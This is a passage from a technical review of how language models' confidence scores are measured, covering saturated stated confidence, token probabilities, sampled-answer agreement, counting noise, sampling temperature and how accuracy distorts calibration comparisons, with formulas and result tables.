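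Averaging four stated scores had a similar AUARC (0.734) and a slightly higher AUROC (0.678), but took about four times as much computation. The weighted score is therefore an improvement that needs little extra computation, but it requires token probabilities, which are not available for many commercial models. Part of the sparsity also appears to come from recording a single number, since the model's probabilities vary more finely than its text.

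### A screen for saturated scores

Cacioli (2026), in *Verbal Confidence Saturation in 3–9B Open-Weight Instruction-Tuned LLMs*, borrowed an idea from clinical psychology, where psychologists check whether someone's questionnaire answers are usable before they interpret them. The screen counts scores of at least 0.50 as high and the rest as low, and then applies these checks in order:

1. If there are fewer than three distinct scores, or more than 95% of scores are on the same side of 0.50, the scores are invalid.
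2. If any combination of high or low score and correct or incorrect answer has fewer than five cases, there is too little data to decide.
3. If at least half of the correct answers have low scores, the scores are invalid.
4. If at least 95% of the incorrect answers have high scores, the scores are invalid.
5. If low scores are more common among correct answers than among incorrect ones, the scores are invalid.

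The last three checks also require a confidence interval that supports the verdict. Cacioli pre-registered the study, predicting that at least four of seven small instruction-tuned models would fail, and all seven did. On 524 TriviaQA questions, 92% of their scores, on average, were 95 or higher, and two models never gave a score below 50.

The screen's cut-off affects this verdict. In the example of 1,000 answers, every score is at least 0.50, so the model would fail the first check. Yet its KS distance is 0.357, and 95% of the answers given its top score are correct. Cacioli's models also ranked answers slightly better than chance, with AUROCs from 0.527 to 0.683. Failing the screen therefore means a threshold at 0.50 is nearly useless, but a higher threshold might still help. For most of Cacioli's models it wouldn't help much, because so few answers score below 95.

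Cacioli also tried replacing the numbers with ten verbal categories, from "No chance" to "Almost certain". Five models that had answered most questions correctly with the numeric prompt now got fewer than 5% right, and a program could not read most replies from the other two. This may be because the prompt asked the models to classify their confidence in "the answer above" without asking for an answer. The result comes from one prompt that worked badly, so it doesn't show that categories are worse than numbers.

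Cacioli tested small models with one short numeric prompt and always took the most likely output. Larger models, or the same models with different prompts, might pass the screen. Cacioli recommends running it before calculating calibration or using the scores to decide which answers to withhold, and Dai and Wang also advise evaluators to look at the distribution of scores first. A table showing how often each score occurs takes a minute to make and would reveal most of these problems.

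### Changing the scale

If a model's scores expressed a stable estimate, changing the scale would change little except the units. Dai and Wang tested this by asking for confidence on thirteen different scales. When they raised the bottom of the scale from 0 to 60, the models' answers stayed near the top instead of spreading over the new range. On a scale from 3 to 38, up to 21% of a model's replies were well outside that range, and most scores were still multiples of five.

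A confidence scale from 0 to 20 worked best. Metacognitive efficiency compares how well a model's confidence separates right from wrong answers with how well the model does the task. Changing the scale from 0–100 to 0–20 raised it from 0.92 to 0.95 for GPT-5.2 and from 0.74 to 0.79 for Gemini 3.1 Pro. Asking GPT-5.2 to act as a calibrated forecaster made almost no difference.

Some of these differences may come from how they were measured. The researchers converted every scale to run from 0 to 1 and then counted scores above a fixed threshold, such as 0.9. On a scale from 0 to 10, only a 10 exceeds that threshold, while on a scale from 0 to 20, both 19 and 20 do. On the scale from 60 to 100, a stated 90 becomes 0.75. Comparing the scales by AUROC would avoid the fixed threshold. The clustering at round numbers can be detected without a threshold, so it is better evidence about the models.

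### When stability is no virtue

Xia, Ulmer and colleagues (2026), in *Calibration Is Not Enough*, propose three tests of how confidence scores respond to changes in the prompt or the answer. Robustness is 1 minus the average standard deviation of the scores when the prompt changes but the answer's meaning doesn't. Stability is the same quantity for answers sampled from a single prompt that differ in wording but not in meaning. Sensitivity measures how much more the scores differ between answers with different meanings than between answers with the same meaning.

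On science questions from the SciQ dataset, stated confidence scored 0.99 for robustness, 1.00 for stability and 0.03 for sensitivity, averaged over 11 models. The low sensitivity means that confidence hardly changed when the model gave a different answer. The high robustness and stability scores are therefore less reassuring than they look, because confidence that doesn't depend on the answer can't depend on the answer's wording.

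In a simulation by Xia and colleagues, each question has its own probability of being answered correctly, and these probabilities are spread evenly from 0 to 1. The confidence score equals the question's probability whatever the model answers. This score has an ECE of about 0.01, an AUROC of 0.83 and perfect stability, but its sensitivity is 0. Its KS distance would be 0.5, entirely because of differences between questions.

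Saturated scores also make high robustness easy to achieve. If a model alternates between 0.95 and 1.00, the standard deviation can't exceed 0.025, so robustness is at least 0.975 even if each new prompt reshuffles which answers get which score. This may help reconcile these results with the very low rank correlations between answer formats in the five Qwen2.5 models. Xia and colleagues also changed the prompts only mildly, for example from "answer the question" to "provide an answer to the question".

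Sensitivity also has a limit: it doesn't use correctness labels, so it can't show whether the better answer gets the higher score. In the simulation, a score drawn at random for each answer had a sensitivity of 0.18, six times that of stated confidence on SciQ.

### Is stated confidence better than token probability?

Researchers disagree about whether a model's stated confidence or its token probabilities give the better score. Kim and Kang show that the evaluator's choices can determine the result. On 20 combinations of model and dataset, they kept the answers and stated scores fixed and varied how they calculated the token score.

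The text placed before the answer made the largest difference.

| Text before the answer | AUROC, stated confidence | AUROC, token score | Average gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| The question alone | 0.702 | 0.568 | +0.134 |
| An instruction to give a short guess | 0.702 | 0.722 | −0.019 |
| The prompt that produced the answer | 0.702 | 0.757 | −0.055 |

Stated confidence looks clearly better than the token score after a bare question, but clearly worse after the prompt that produced the answer. The better score changed between these two contexts in 8 of the 20 combinations, counting only cases where the 95% intervals excluded a tie in both contexts. Most of the shift came from asking for a short guess, and asking for a probability hardly affected the ranking.

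The better score also changed in 8 combinations under ECE, but for a different reason. The token scores were usually too low after the bare question and always too high after the full prompt, so which context looked better calibrated depended largely on the model's accuracy. In the combinations with accuracy below 50%, the full prompt never gave the better-calibrated token score.

Other choices had smaller effects or mattered only in some contexts:

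| Choice | Average change in the ECE gap, question alone | Average change in the ECE gap, full prompt |
|---|---|---|
| Exact match instead of a looser grading rule | 0.181 | 0.005 |
| First token only instead of all tokens | 0.054 | 0.060 |
| Reference answer instead of the model's own | 0.054 | 0.224 |
| KS calibration error instead of ten-bin ECE | 0.015 | 0.009 |

Replacing the model's own answer with the reference answer breaks the alignment rule and can make the token score look better than it is. With the full prompt, the token AUROC rose from 0.757 to 0.783, and a different score came out better in 7 of the 20 combinations. A model that assigns a high probability to the reference answer has probably answered correctly, but a user who had the reference answer wouldn't need a confidence score.

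The choice of calibration measure mattered least, so anyone comparing these two kinds of score should consider the prompt before the choice of bins. The token probabilities are real properties of the model in each context, but no context is neutral. Kim and Kang recommend publishing the full prompt with the result and, if the score will decide whether to show an answer, obtaining the score with the prompt that produced that answer.

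### Right answers and plausible wrong ones

Kim and Kang also tested stated confidence on answers the model had not produced itself, by writing an answer into its reply and having it add only the probability. Across 12,540 pairs, the reference answer scored on average only 0.056 higher than a wrong answer that another model had given to the same question. The reference answer scored higher in 32% of pairs, the same in 46% and lower in 22%. If each tie counts as half, the reference answer scored higher in 55% of pairs, compared with 50% for guessing.

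The models' confidence did depend to some extent on the answer, since it dropped to an average of 0.183 when the answer supplied was to an unrelated question. But on TriviaQA, replacing the first listed spelling of a correct answer with the reference form raised confidence by 0.114, twice the average difference between correct and wrong answers. With the first listed spelling, wrong answers scored 0.019 higher than correct ones. The test therefore partly measures how familiar the wording is. Wrong answers produced by another model also make the test hard, because they are likely to seem plausible to the model under study too.

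These results are compatible with the AUROC of 0.702 for the models' own answers, since part of that figure may come from lower confidence on hard questions. A developer who wants to choose between candidate answers needs a test like this one, and these models, with 7 to 9 billion parameters, did poorly on it.

Kumaran suggests that stated confidence partly reflects something other than the chance of being correct. Four models answered questions and rated their confidence. Later, each model saw its answer again and chose whether to give it to a user or say "I don't know". Stated confidence predicted correctness with AUROCs of 0.51 to 0.68, compared with 0.62 to 0.80 for token probabilities. In nearly every test, stated confidence predicted the later choice better than it predicted correctness.

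The models may have abstained whenever their confidence was low, in which case stated confidence would predict abstention even if it were only a noisy estimate of correctness. To test this, Kumaran removed the part of stated confidence that the token probabilities could predict. The remainder still predicted whether the model later abstained, but it predicted correctness only slightly better than chance. This suggests that stated confidence partly reflects the model's tendency to keep an answer rather than abstain, though token probabilities are an imperfect measure of the model's information about correctness. *Wired for Overconfidence* (Zhao, He and colleagues, 2026) reports a similar pattern inside two models with 3 billion parameters, where the components that inflate stated confidence respond to the chosen answer largely regardless of whether it is correct.

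### Six models and three short texts

In one case study, some models were more confident when they were wrong. In *Which Answer Did the Seventeen-Year-Old Write?*, Lee (2026) gave six models three handwritten exam answers to the questions "What is happiness? Are you happy?" The models had to match the answers to a 17-year-old man, a 28-year-old woman and a 45-year-old man, and rate their confidence in each match. Lee chose the texts because they contradict stereotypes. The youngest writer's answer is the most formal, and the oldest writer's is mostly about ice hockey.

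| Model | Mean confidence | Standard deviation | Correlation with correctness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5 | 67.7 | 7.0 | +0.119 |
| DeepSeek V4 | 88.0 | 5.2 | +0.015 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 62.4 | 12.6 | −0.015 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 88.3 | 5.7 | −0.143 |
| Grok 4.5 | 73.3 | 8.0 | −0.207 |
| GPT-4o | 84.6 | 7.6 | −0.273 |

The three negative correlations at the bottom are statistically significant by the usual test. For these models, a reviewer who checked only the low-confidence matches would have missed more errors than one who checked matches at random.

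The usual test assumes that matches are independent, but these are far from independent. The 396 matches from GPT-4o come from 132 sessions with the same three texts, and within a session, one wrong match makes at least one other wrong. If a model is regularly sure that the hockey fan is young, that mistake can produce a negative correlation over hundreds of matches. Lee acknowledges the clustering and presents the work as a study of one mechanism, not an estimate of how often it occurs.

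The near-zero correlation for DeepSeek V4 is harder to interpret because its scores barely varied. The model was still clearly overconfident on this task. When Lee presented the texts without context, it was right 23% of the time, with an average confidence of 88%. This is good evidence that DeepSeek V4 misjudges these three writers, but assessing its confidence in general would require many more texts, including some by authors who write as a reader would expect.

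## Counting noise and answer grouping in sampled confidence

Sampled confidence, the share of $k$ repeated answers that mean the same as the answer being scored, is always a multiple of $1/k$.

The score estimates the agreement rate, which is the share of samples that would give the answer being scored with unlimited sampling. Chance and mistakes in grouping answers both distort this estimate. Even the exact agreement rate can mislead, because a model may give the same wrong answer every time.

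### The error from counting

Suppose the evaluator fixes an answer to each question beforehand, and let $q$ be the probability that a sampled answer agrees with it. Suppose also that $q$ is spread evenly from 0 to 1 across questions, and that each fixed answer is correct with probability $q$. With unlimited samples, the score would equal $q$ and ECE would be 0.

With $k$ samples, the number $J$ that agree with the answer varies by chance. Averaging over all values of $q$, every count from 0 to $k$ is equally likely:

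$$P(J=j) = \int_0^1 \binom{k}{j} q^j (1-q)^{k-j}\,dq = \frac{1}{k+1}$$

The accuracy of answers with count $j$ is the average of $q$, weighted by how likely each $q$ is to produce that count:

$$P(Y=1 \mid J=j) = (k+1)\int_0^1 q\,\binom{k}{j} q^j (1-q)^{k-j}\,dq = \frac{j+1}{k+2}$$

With ten samples, a score of $j/10$ thus has an accuracy of $(j+1)/12$. Answers with unanimous agreement are right 91.7% of the time, not 100%, because some of them have an agreement rate of 0.8 or 0.9 and happened to agree in all ten samples. Answers with a score of 0 are right 8.3% of the time. High scores look overconfident and low scores underconfident, although the agreement rates are perfectly calibrated.

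The gap between accuracy and score is $(k-2j)/(k(k+2))$. For an even number of samples, its average size is

$$\text{ECE} = \frac{1}{2(k+1)}$$

This is 0.045 for ten samples. More questions don't reduce it, because the error arises within each question.

Counting noise also weakens separation, since it can put two answers in the wrong order. If two answers have agreement rates of 0.8 and 0.6, ten samples of each will misorder them about 10% of the time and tie them another 12% of the time. Under the same assumptions, with $k$ samples per answer, AUROC is $\frac{1}{2} + \frac{k}{3(k+1)}$, and for even $k$ the KS distance is $\frac{k}{2(k+1)}$.

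| Samples per question | Accuracy at a score of 1 | ECE | KS distance | AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 0.833 | 0.100 | 0.400 | 0.767 |
| 10 | 0.917 | 0.045 | 0.455 | 0.803 |
| 20 | 0.955 | 0.024 | 0.476 | 0.817 |
| 50 | 0.981 | 0.010 | 0.490 | 0.827 |
| Unlimited | 1 | 0 | 0.500 | 0.833 |

Scoring each answer $(j+1)/(k+2)$ instead of $j/k$ would remove the calibration error in this example, but it wouldn't restore the lost separation because the order of the scores would stay the same. When agreement rates are evenly spread, $j/k$ is the most likely value of $q$, but accuracy depends on the average value. *Diversity-Enhanced Reasoning for Subjective Questions* (2025) gives the matching probability distribution for any number of answer groups.

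The correction works only if agreement rates are evenly spread. If every question had an agreement rate of 0.7, ten samples per question would scatter the scores mostly between 0.5 and 0.9, while accuracy would stay at 0.7 at every score, and ECE would be 0.112. Recalibration on labelled answers does not require this assumption.

Lamb, Ivanova and colleagues (2026), in *Improving Semantic Uncertainty Quantification in Language Model Question-Answering via Token-Level Temperature Scaling*, varied the number of samples from 5 to 25 for a Llama model on factual questions. Calibration improved until about ten samples and then levelled off, while AUROC hardly changed.

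Matta and colleagues report a larger effect. Across six models, RMS calibration error fell from 0.436 with four samples to 0.339 with 16. Part of this drop probably comes from their scoring method, which scores each sampled answer by the share of all samples that match it, including itself. An answer that no other sample repeats therefore scores 0.25 with four samples and 0.06 with 16. Counting matches only among the other $k-1$ samples would remove this inflation.

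### Choosing and scoring with the same samples

Evaluators usually score the most common answer, using the same samples to find it and to measure its share. Chance then pushes the score up, an effect economists call the winner's curse, because the most common answer is often one that happened to come up more than usual in those samples.

Suppose a model gives one answer 60% of the time and another 40% of the time. With ten samples, the share of whichever answer appears more often averages 0.647. The evaluator could instead choose the answer with one set of ten samples and score it with a separate set. The evaluator would then choose the less likely answer 27% of the time, counting ties as half, so the score would average 0.547. This is below 0.6, but it matches the average probability that the model gives the chosen answer.

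*A Semantic-Sampling Framework for Evaluating Calibration in Open-Ended Question Answering*, published in May 2026, analyses both methods under the name Sem-ECE. Let $\hat\pi_N(a)$ be the share of answer $a$ in the first set of samples, $\hat{a}$ the most common answer there, and $\hat\pi_E$ the shares in the held-out set. The two scores are

$$\hat{c}_{\text{same}} = \max_a \hat\pi_N(a), \qquad \hat{c}_{\text{held-out}} = \hat\pi_E(\hat{a})$$

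The framework uses each score to calculate an ordinary ECE with ten bins. Its theorems show that as the number of samples grows, both versions approach the ECE that the true agreement rates would give. The average error in the score shrinks exponentially on questions with a clear favourite, but only in proportion to $1/\sqrt{n}$ on questions where the top two answers are nearly tied, where $n$ is the number of samples used to choose the answer.

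If the model is overconfident on those near-ties, the held-out version gives a lower ECE, but not necessarily a more accurate one. The theorem that the held-out ECE is closer to the limiting value covers only questions where $\Delta\sqrt{n/p}$ is below about 0.61, where $\Delta$ is the difference between the probabilities of the top two answers and $p$ is their sum. Above that threshold, the held-out score underestimates the top answer's agreement rate by more than the same-sample score overestimates it. The 60–40 example is just above the threshold, with the held-out score 0.053 too low and the same-sample score 0.047 too high.

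The researchers tested five commercial models on three sets of open-ended questions, with 50 samples per question. GPT-5.4 grouped the answers. For the same-sample score they used all 50, and for the held-out score they averaged ten random splits into 25 and 25. They also asked for a stated confidence in every sample and averaged it. These are the ECEs on SimpleQA:

| Model | Accuracy | Stated confidence | Same samples | Held-out samples |
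|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | 0.336 | 0.515 | 0.198 | 0.179 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 0.482 | 0.203 | 0.353 | 0.345 |
| Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite | 0.609 | 0.377 | 0.181 | 0.172 |
| Grok 4.20 | 0.229 | 0.606 | 0.365 | 0.349 |
| Mistral Large | 0.260 | 0.602 | 0.522 | 0.512 |

The held-out ECE was lower than the same-sample ECE for all 15 combinations of model and question set, and lower than the ECE of stated confidence for 12. Stated confidence did better for the other three, which were Claude Opus 4.6 on SimpleQA and PopQA and Mistral Large on PopQA. The comparison slightly favours sampling because the researchers treated any stated confidence they couldn't read as 100%.

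Holding out samples lowered ECE by only 0.006 to 0.020, which is small compared with the calibration errors that remained. Claude Opus 4.6 had an average same-sample score of 0.835 on SimpleQA but was right 48.2% of the time. The 0.353 difference accounts for its entire ECE. With 50 samples, the winner's curse adds little to the error, which comes mainly from these models giving the same answer across samples far more often than they are right.

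### Temperature sets the scale

Evaluators can change the agreement rate without changing the model, because the rate depends on the sampling temperature. The model divides its raw token scores by this number before turning them into probabilities. A low temperature concentrates the probability on the most likely tokens, so repeated answers become more alike. At a temperature close to zero, all samples are the same and every answer has an agreement rate of 1.

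Torrielli, Schneider-Kamp and Galke Poech (2026), in *Confidence and Calibration of Activation Oracles*, measured this effect on activation oracles, language models trained to describe another model's internal activations in words. The oracle had to name a secret word that the other model had learned to hide. The researchers drew 20 answers for each of 6,000 test cases and scored the most common word. The results below are for the oracle built on Qwen3-8B.

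| Temperature | ECE | AUROC |
|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | 0.334 | 0.784 |
| 0.5 | 0.193 | 0.810 |
| 0.7 | 0.097 | 0.830 |
| 1.0 | 0.057 | 0.829 |
| 1.5 | 0.083 | 0.824 |

ECE changes almost sixfold while AUROC moves by less than 0.05. An ECE for sampled confidence therefore applies to a model at only one temperature, and readers can't compare two such figures without knowing the temperature of each.

The best-calibrated temperature varies by model. It was 1.0 for this oracle and 2.0 for one built on Qwen3.6-27B. Torrielli and colleagues choose the temperature at which average agreement matches accuracy on a few labelled examples. Five secret words were enough to bring ECE on the others close to its best value. This rule removes the gap between average confidence and accuracy, but it doesn't guarantee that each confidence score matches the accuracy of the answers given that score.

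Lamb and colleagues found that temperature also affects separation on factual questions. They used semantic entropy, which is low when nearly all sampled answers share one meaning and high when their meanings vary widely. For Qwen2.5-7B on SQuAD, semantic entropy's AUROC was 0.569 at a temperature of 1.0, 0.666 at 0.5, and 0.780 at a temperature fitted to labelled data. Some of this difference may come from the labels, since the samples determine which answer is graded. When they instead graded a separate answer made of the model's most likely tokens, AUROC varied less, from 0.590 to 0.707.

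### Mistakes by the judge that groups answers

Grouping mistakes can raise or lower the score. If eight of ten samples give the same answer, five in one wording and three in another, a judge that treats the two wordings as different answers lowers the score from 0.8 to 0.5. A judge that merges different answers raises the score, and the merged group may contain both right and wrong answers, so it can't be labeled as simply correct or incorrect.

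Suppose the judge compares each sample with the answer under test. It recognises a true match with probability $s$ and accepts a false one with probability $f$. The average score is then

$$s\,q + f\,(1-q)$$

With $s = 0.9$ and $f = 0.05$, an answer the model always gives scores 0.90 on average, and one it never gives scores 0.05. More samples bring the scores closer to these wrong values. If $s$ and $f$ are the same for every question, the average scores stay in the same order and recalibration can correct their scale. In practice, a judge probably matches years more reliably than long descriptions, and in that case the errors also change how the answers rank.

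*Pair-Dependent Judge Errors Change the Minimax Rate of Semantic Entropy* (2026) studies judges that compare samples in pairs and make more mistakes on some pairs than others. Even if the evaluator knows every error rate, the pattern of mistakes affects how fast an estimate of semantic entropy improves with more samples.

The way evaluators label a group of answers can hide grouping errors. Lamb and colleagues group two answers if an entailment model finds that each implies the other. They then check up to four answers from the largest group and count the response as correct if any of them is right. This helps keep odd phrasing from causing a right answer to be marked wrong, but if the group mixes meanings, a mostly wrong group can be counted as correct.

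### When the model repeats one mistake

More samples and a perfect judge don't help if the model keeps giving the same wrong answer. Li, He and colleagues call such cases "stably wrong" in *From Sampling to Cognition* (AAAI 2026). They drew ten answers from Llama-3-8B for each TriviaQA question. When all ten were wrong, they were sometimes scattered over many answers and sometimes all the same. Agreement correctly gives the scattered answers low scores, but it gives the repeated mistake a score of 1.

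Their measure separates the two cases by combining the share of correct samples with the entropy of the wrong ones. It requires the reference answer, so it can't score answers to new questions. Li and colleagues use it as a training target for stated confidence. Averaged over two question sets, Llama-3-8B had an ECE of 7.5% and an AUROC of 0.642 after this training, compared with 10.2% and 0.614 when the target was the share of correct samples alone.

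Tan, Sun and colleagues (2025), in *Too Consistent to Detect*, found that agreement, measured by semantic entropy, poorly separates these mistakes from correct answers. They called an error self-consistent if 15 sampled answers all matched the model's most likely answer and that answer was wrong. For Llama-3.1-8B on science questions, semantic entropy had an AUROC of 0.461 for self-consistent errors and 0.882 for errors that varied between samples. Across four models and two datasets, the AUROC for self-consistent errors ranged from 0.36 to 0.54.

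That failure follows almost directly from the definition, because an error with unanimous agreement already has the best possible score. More worryingly, self-consistent errors stayed about as frequent or became slightly more frequent in larger Qwen and Llama models, while inconsistent errors became far less frequent. Self-consistent errors therefore make up a larger share of the larger models' errors.

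Reasoning before answering seems to have a similar effect. Althoubi (2026), in *Reasoning Concentrates Errors, and Self-Consistency Never Notices*, switched the reasoning mode of two Qwen3 models on and off without changing their weights. For each problem, he drew eight answers and calculated the chance that two randomly chosen wrong ones were the same:

$$C = \sum_a \frac{n_a(n_a-1)}{n(n-1)}$$

Here $n$ is the number of wrong answers and $n_a$ the number that gave the wrong answer $a$. With reasoning on, this chance rose in all ten combinations of model and benchmark, for example from 0.379 to 0.509 for the 8-billion-parameter model on MATH-500. Reasoning also made the models wrong less often, so the two settings failed on different problems. But when the comparison was limited to problems on which both settings made at least two errors, the increase held in all nine combinations that had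 enough such problems. Many of the individual intervals are wide, so the evidence is that theechance rose consistently across combinations.

A model's sampled answers can also agree more without being more accurate. *When LLMs Agree, Are They Right?* (Ding, 2026) analysed 265,000 answers that 53 participants in a graduate course collected from OpenAI's GPT-4.1 models, with 50 samples per question. On the multiple-choice science questions of GPQA, GPT-4.1 reached at least 80% agreement in 77% of cases, and the majority answer was wrong in 48% of those. The smaller GPT-4.1 mini reached that level in 62% of cases, and its majority answer was wrong in 36% of those. Its overall accuracy was slightly higher than GPT-4.1's.

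The participants wrote their own prompts and didn't record the exact model versions. Ding therefore repeated the comparison on 48 questions with fixed versions. Average agreement was again higher for GPT-4.1, at 0.89 versus 0.82, while both models were right 48% of the time. The difference in ECE, 0.41 versus 0.34, was too small to be significant with so few questions.

*Black-Box Reliability Certification for AI Agents via Self-Consistency Sampling and Conformal Calibration* (2026) points out that drawing more samples reduces the variance of a majority vote but not its bias, so a model that is systematically wrong becomes more confident in its error. A second model can help if it makes different mistakes. Tan and colleagues found that Llama-3.1-70B consistently made the same error on only 9.6% of the questions where Qwen2.5-14B made self-consistent errors.

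### Agreement, stated confidence and P(True) on SimpleQA

Despite these faults, agreement among sampled answers often separates correct from incorrect answers better than the alternatives. It had the best resolution in the five Qwen2.5 models, and sampling-based scores had the largest KS distances on TriviaQA. In July 2026, Matta and colleagues compared three scores on 1,500 SimpleQA questions. They used a Qwen reasoning model with 30 billion parameters and drew 16 samples per question at a temperature of 0.5. Their logit-based score was a form of Kadavath and colleagues' P(True).

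| Score | AUROC | RMS calibration error |
|---|---|---|
| Sampled agreement | 0.825 | 0.251 |
| Logit-based | 0.596 | 0.700 |
| Stated confidence | 0.559 | 0.778 |

The other two scores were nearly always close to their maximum. But the size of the advantage depends on the model. In a smaller test on 200 questions, agreement had an AUROC of only 0.591 for Llama-3.1-70B and 0.498, no better than chance, for a version trained further on human preferences.

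Matta and colleagues also checked whether the scores obey the rules of probability, using a different dataset, MuSiQue, which has two-step questions such as "Where was the director of this film born?" A model that is told who the director is has only the second step left. Anyone who can answer the full question correctly can also answer the second step, so confidence in the full question should never be higher than confidence in the second step alone. Sampled agreement broke this rule on 31% of questions. Stated confidence broke it on only 4.9%, but mainly because nearly all its scores were close to 1.

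Counting noise could explain some of the 31%. If a model's true agreement rate were 0.7 for both questions, the full question would show higher agreement about 42% of the time with 16 samples of each. The researchers reject noise as the explanation because differences between paraphrased questions grew from 0.438 to 0.508 when they increased the number of samples from 4 to 16. That result covers only paraphrases, so the entailment check needs its own test with more samples.

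A second check found a discrepancy that is harder to attribute to noise. Confidence in the full question should equal confidence in the first step multiplied by confidence in the second step given the first. Sampled agreement differed from this product by 0.257 on average, whereas counting noise with 16 samples would produce an average difference of at most about 0.14. The winner's curse may add to the difference, since the score for the full question is the share of the most common answer.

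Repeated mistakes can violate both rules even with unlimited samples. A model may give the same wrong birthplace every time it gets the full question, then split its answers evenly between two cities when it is given the right director. Its agreement falls from 1 to 0.5 even though it is now more likely to be right. Agreement rates can therefore rank answers well without being accurate probabilities that an answer is correct.

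## Comparing models and question sets of different difficulty

Benchmarks often rank models by a single calibration figure. But ECE depends on accuracy as well as confidence, and the models differ in accuracy. The KS distance and AUROC avoid this problem, but they depend on the mix of easy and hard questions.

### How accuracy alone moves ECE

If a model gives every answer a confidence of $q$ and has an accuracy of $a$, then

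$$\text{ECE} = \lvert a - q \rvert$$

Suppose two models give every answer a confidence of 0.95. One is right 80% of the time and has an ECE of 0.15, and the other is right 40% of the time and has an ECE of 0.55. The more accurate model looks far better calibrated, although neither model's scores separate correct answers from incorrect ones.

Yang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *When Calibration Rankings Reverse*, extend this to scores that vary. Let $\mu_1$ be a model's mean confidence in its correct answers and $\mu_0$ its mean confidence in its incorrect ones. If the model is overconfident in every bin, then

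$$\text{ECE} = \mu_0 - a\,(1 - \mu_1 + \mu_0)$$

In the example of 1,000 answers, $\mu_1$ is 0.785 and $\mu_0$ is 0.718, so the term in brackets is 0.93. As long as every bin stays overconfident, raising accuracy by ten percentage points lowers ECE by about nine, even if the score distributions for correct and incorrect answers don't change.

In the next table, only the proportion of correct answers changes. The score distributions for correct and incorrect answers are the same as in the example.

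| Accuracy | ECE | KS distance | AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.30 | 0.438 | 0.357 | 0.721 |
| 0.50 | 0.270 | 0.357 | 0.721 |
| 0.70 | 0.125 | 0.357 | 0.721 |
| 0.80 | 0.067 | 0.357 | 0.721 |
| 0.90 | 0.121 | 0.357 | 0.721 |

ECE falls until the model becomes mostly underconfident, then rises again. The KS distance doesn't change because it compares the share of correct answers at or below each score with the share of incorrect answers. If every correct answer counts twice, the number of correct answers at each score and their total both double, so $F_1$ stays the same. AUROC doesn't depend on the group sizes either, because it compares a random correct answer with a random incorrect one.

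### Three ways to match models on correctness

In a June 2026 study, Yang and colleagues looked for this effect in eight pairs of open-weight models. Some pairs were a large and a small model from one family, and others were the same model with more or less reasoning. They used five question sets and three kinds of score: stated confidence, P(True) and agreement among ten samples. Across the 40 combinations of pair and question set, the correlation between the difference in accuracy and the difference in ECE was −0.670 (95% interval −0.81 to −0.45). Some pairs share a model, so the interval is probably too narrow. The correlation also doesn't prove that accuracy explains the whole difference in ECE, since a more accurate model may also assign confidence better.

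The researchers therefore compared the models again in three ways. The first keeps only the questions that both models answered correctly or both answered incorrectly, which gives them equal accuracy. The second keeps every question but reweights the more accurate model's answers. If its accuracy is $a_A$ and the other model's is $a_B$, each of its correct answers gets the weight $a_B/a_A$ and each incorrect one $(1-a_B)/(1-a_A)$, which lowers its weighted accuracy to $a_B$. In the third, each model rates both models' answers, so they score the same set of right and wrong answers.

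The results can differ widely. These are the ECEs, in percent, for the stated confidence of two Qwen2.5 models on TriviaQA. The smaller model answered 41.4% of the questions correctly and the larger one 71.7%.

| Comparison | 7 billion parameters | 72 billion parameters |
|---|---|---|
| All answers, unadjusted | 32.8 | 20.6 |
| Questions with the same outcome | 27.0 | 27.6 |
| Larger model reweighted | 32.8 | 40.0 |
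| Both models rate both answers | 28.4 | 18.6 |

The larger model's advantage vanishes under the first method, turns into a clear disadvantage under the second and mostly survives under the third.

The ranking reversed in 265 of 720 comparisons across all models, question sets, kinds of score and matching methods, using both ECE and the Brier score. Reversals were much rarer when the two accuracies were less than ten points apart. Many of the 265 reversals were by small margins, and 122 appeared in at least 95% of the samples when the researchers resampled the questions.

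Each method has a drawback. Keeping only questions with the same outcome discards those that only one model answered correctly. It retained a median of 78% of questions, and 55% for one pair of Llama models on FreshQA. Reweighting keeps all the answers but relies heavily on a few of them. For the Qwen2.5 pair on TriviaQA, each wrong answer from the larger model counts 2.07 times and each right one 0.58 times, which makes 1,500 answers about as informative as 1,033 unweighted ones. In the worst case in the study, the effective sample was 14% of the actual one. Rating both answers changes the task, because a model may rate its own answer higher than another model's.

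More seriously, reweighting can make a calibrated model look miscalibrated. Suppose one model gives every answer a confidence of 0.8 and is right 80% of the time, while another gives 0.4 and is right 40% of the time. Both have an ECE of 0. Reweighting the first model's answers to match the second's 40% accuracy leaves their confidence at 0.8, so the first model's ECE rises to 0.40.

Something similar probably happened with the Qwen2.5 models. If both were overconfident in every bin, mean confidence was about 74% for the smaller model and 92% for the larger. The larger model was then 18 points more confident but 30 points more accurate. Reweighting removes all of the extra accuracy but only some of the extra confidence.

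Wang and colleagues faced the same problem on questions that one version of a model answered correctly and another incorrectly, where the pooled accuracy is always 50%. They rescaled each pair of scores to allow for the selection. If the two versions gave confidences of $p_1$ and $p_2$, the first score becomes

$$\frac{p_1(1-p_2)}{p_1(1-p_2)+p_2(1-p_1)}$$

If both scores are calibrated and the two outcomes are otherwise independent, this is the probability that the first version is correct, given that exactly one of them is.

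Yang and colleagues recommend reporting the reweighted figure by default. That figure is better evidence about the confidence a model assigns to its right and wrong answers than about calibration, and the KS distance and AUROC already describe that confidence without any weights. Anyone who relies on a model's stated confidence still needs the unadjusted ECE. Publishing accuracy and mean confidence next to it would usually show whether the model with the lower ECE is less overconfident or only more accurate.

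### Pooling an easy set with a hard one

A change in the number of correct answers leaves the KS distance and AUROC unchanged only if the score distributions for correct and incorrect answers stay the same. A new mix of questions usually changes those distributions too.

Suppose a model answers 500 easy questions, gets 90% right and gives every answer a confidence of 0.9. It then answers 500 hard questions, gets 30% right and gives every answer 0.7. Within each set all the scores are equal, so the KS distance is 0 and AUROC is 0.5. Pooling the sets gives these counts:

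| Confidence | Correct | Incorrect |
|---|---|---|
| 0.7 (hard set) | 150 | 350 |
| 0.9 (easy set) | 450 | 50 |
| All | 600 | 400 |

Of the 400 incorrect answers, 350 (0.875) have a score of 0.7, as do 150 of the 600 correct answers (0.25), so the KS distance is 0.875 − 0.25 = 0.625. There are 240,000 pairs of one correct and one incorrect answer. The correct answer scores higher in 157,500 of them and ties in 75,000. Counting each tie as half, AUROC is (157,500 + 37,500)/240,000 = 0.8125.

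These values are useful if the model's users ask the same mix of questions and don't know in advance which are hard, because the confidence scores help identify the hard ones. A reviewer with time to check 500 answers would start with those scored 0.7 and find 350 of the 400 errors, compared with about 200 in a random selection.

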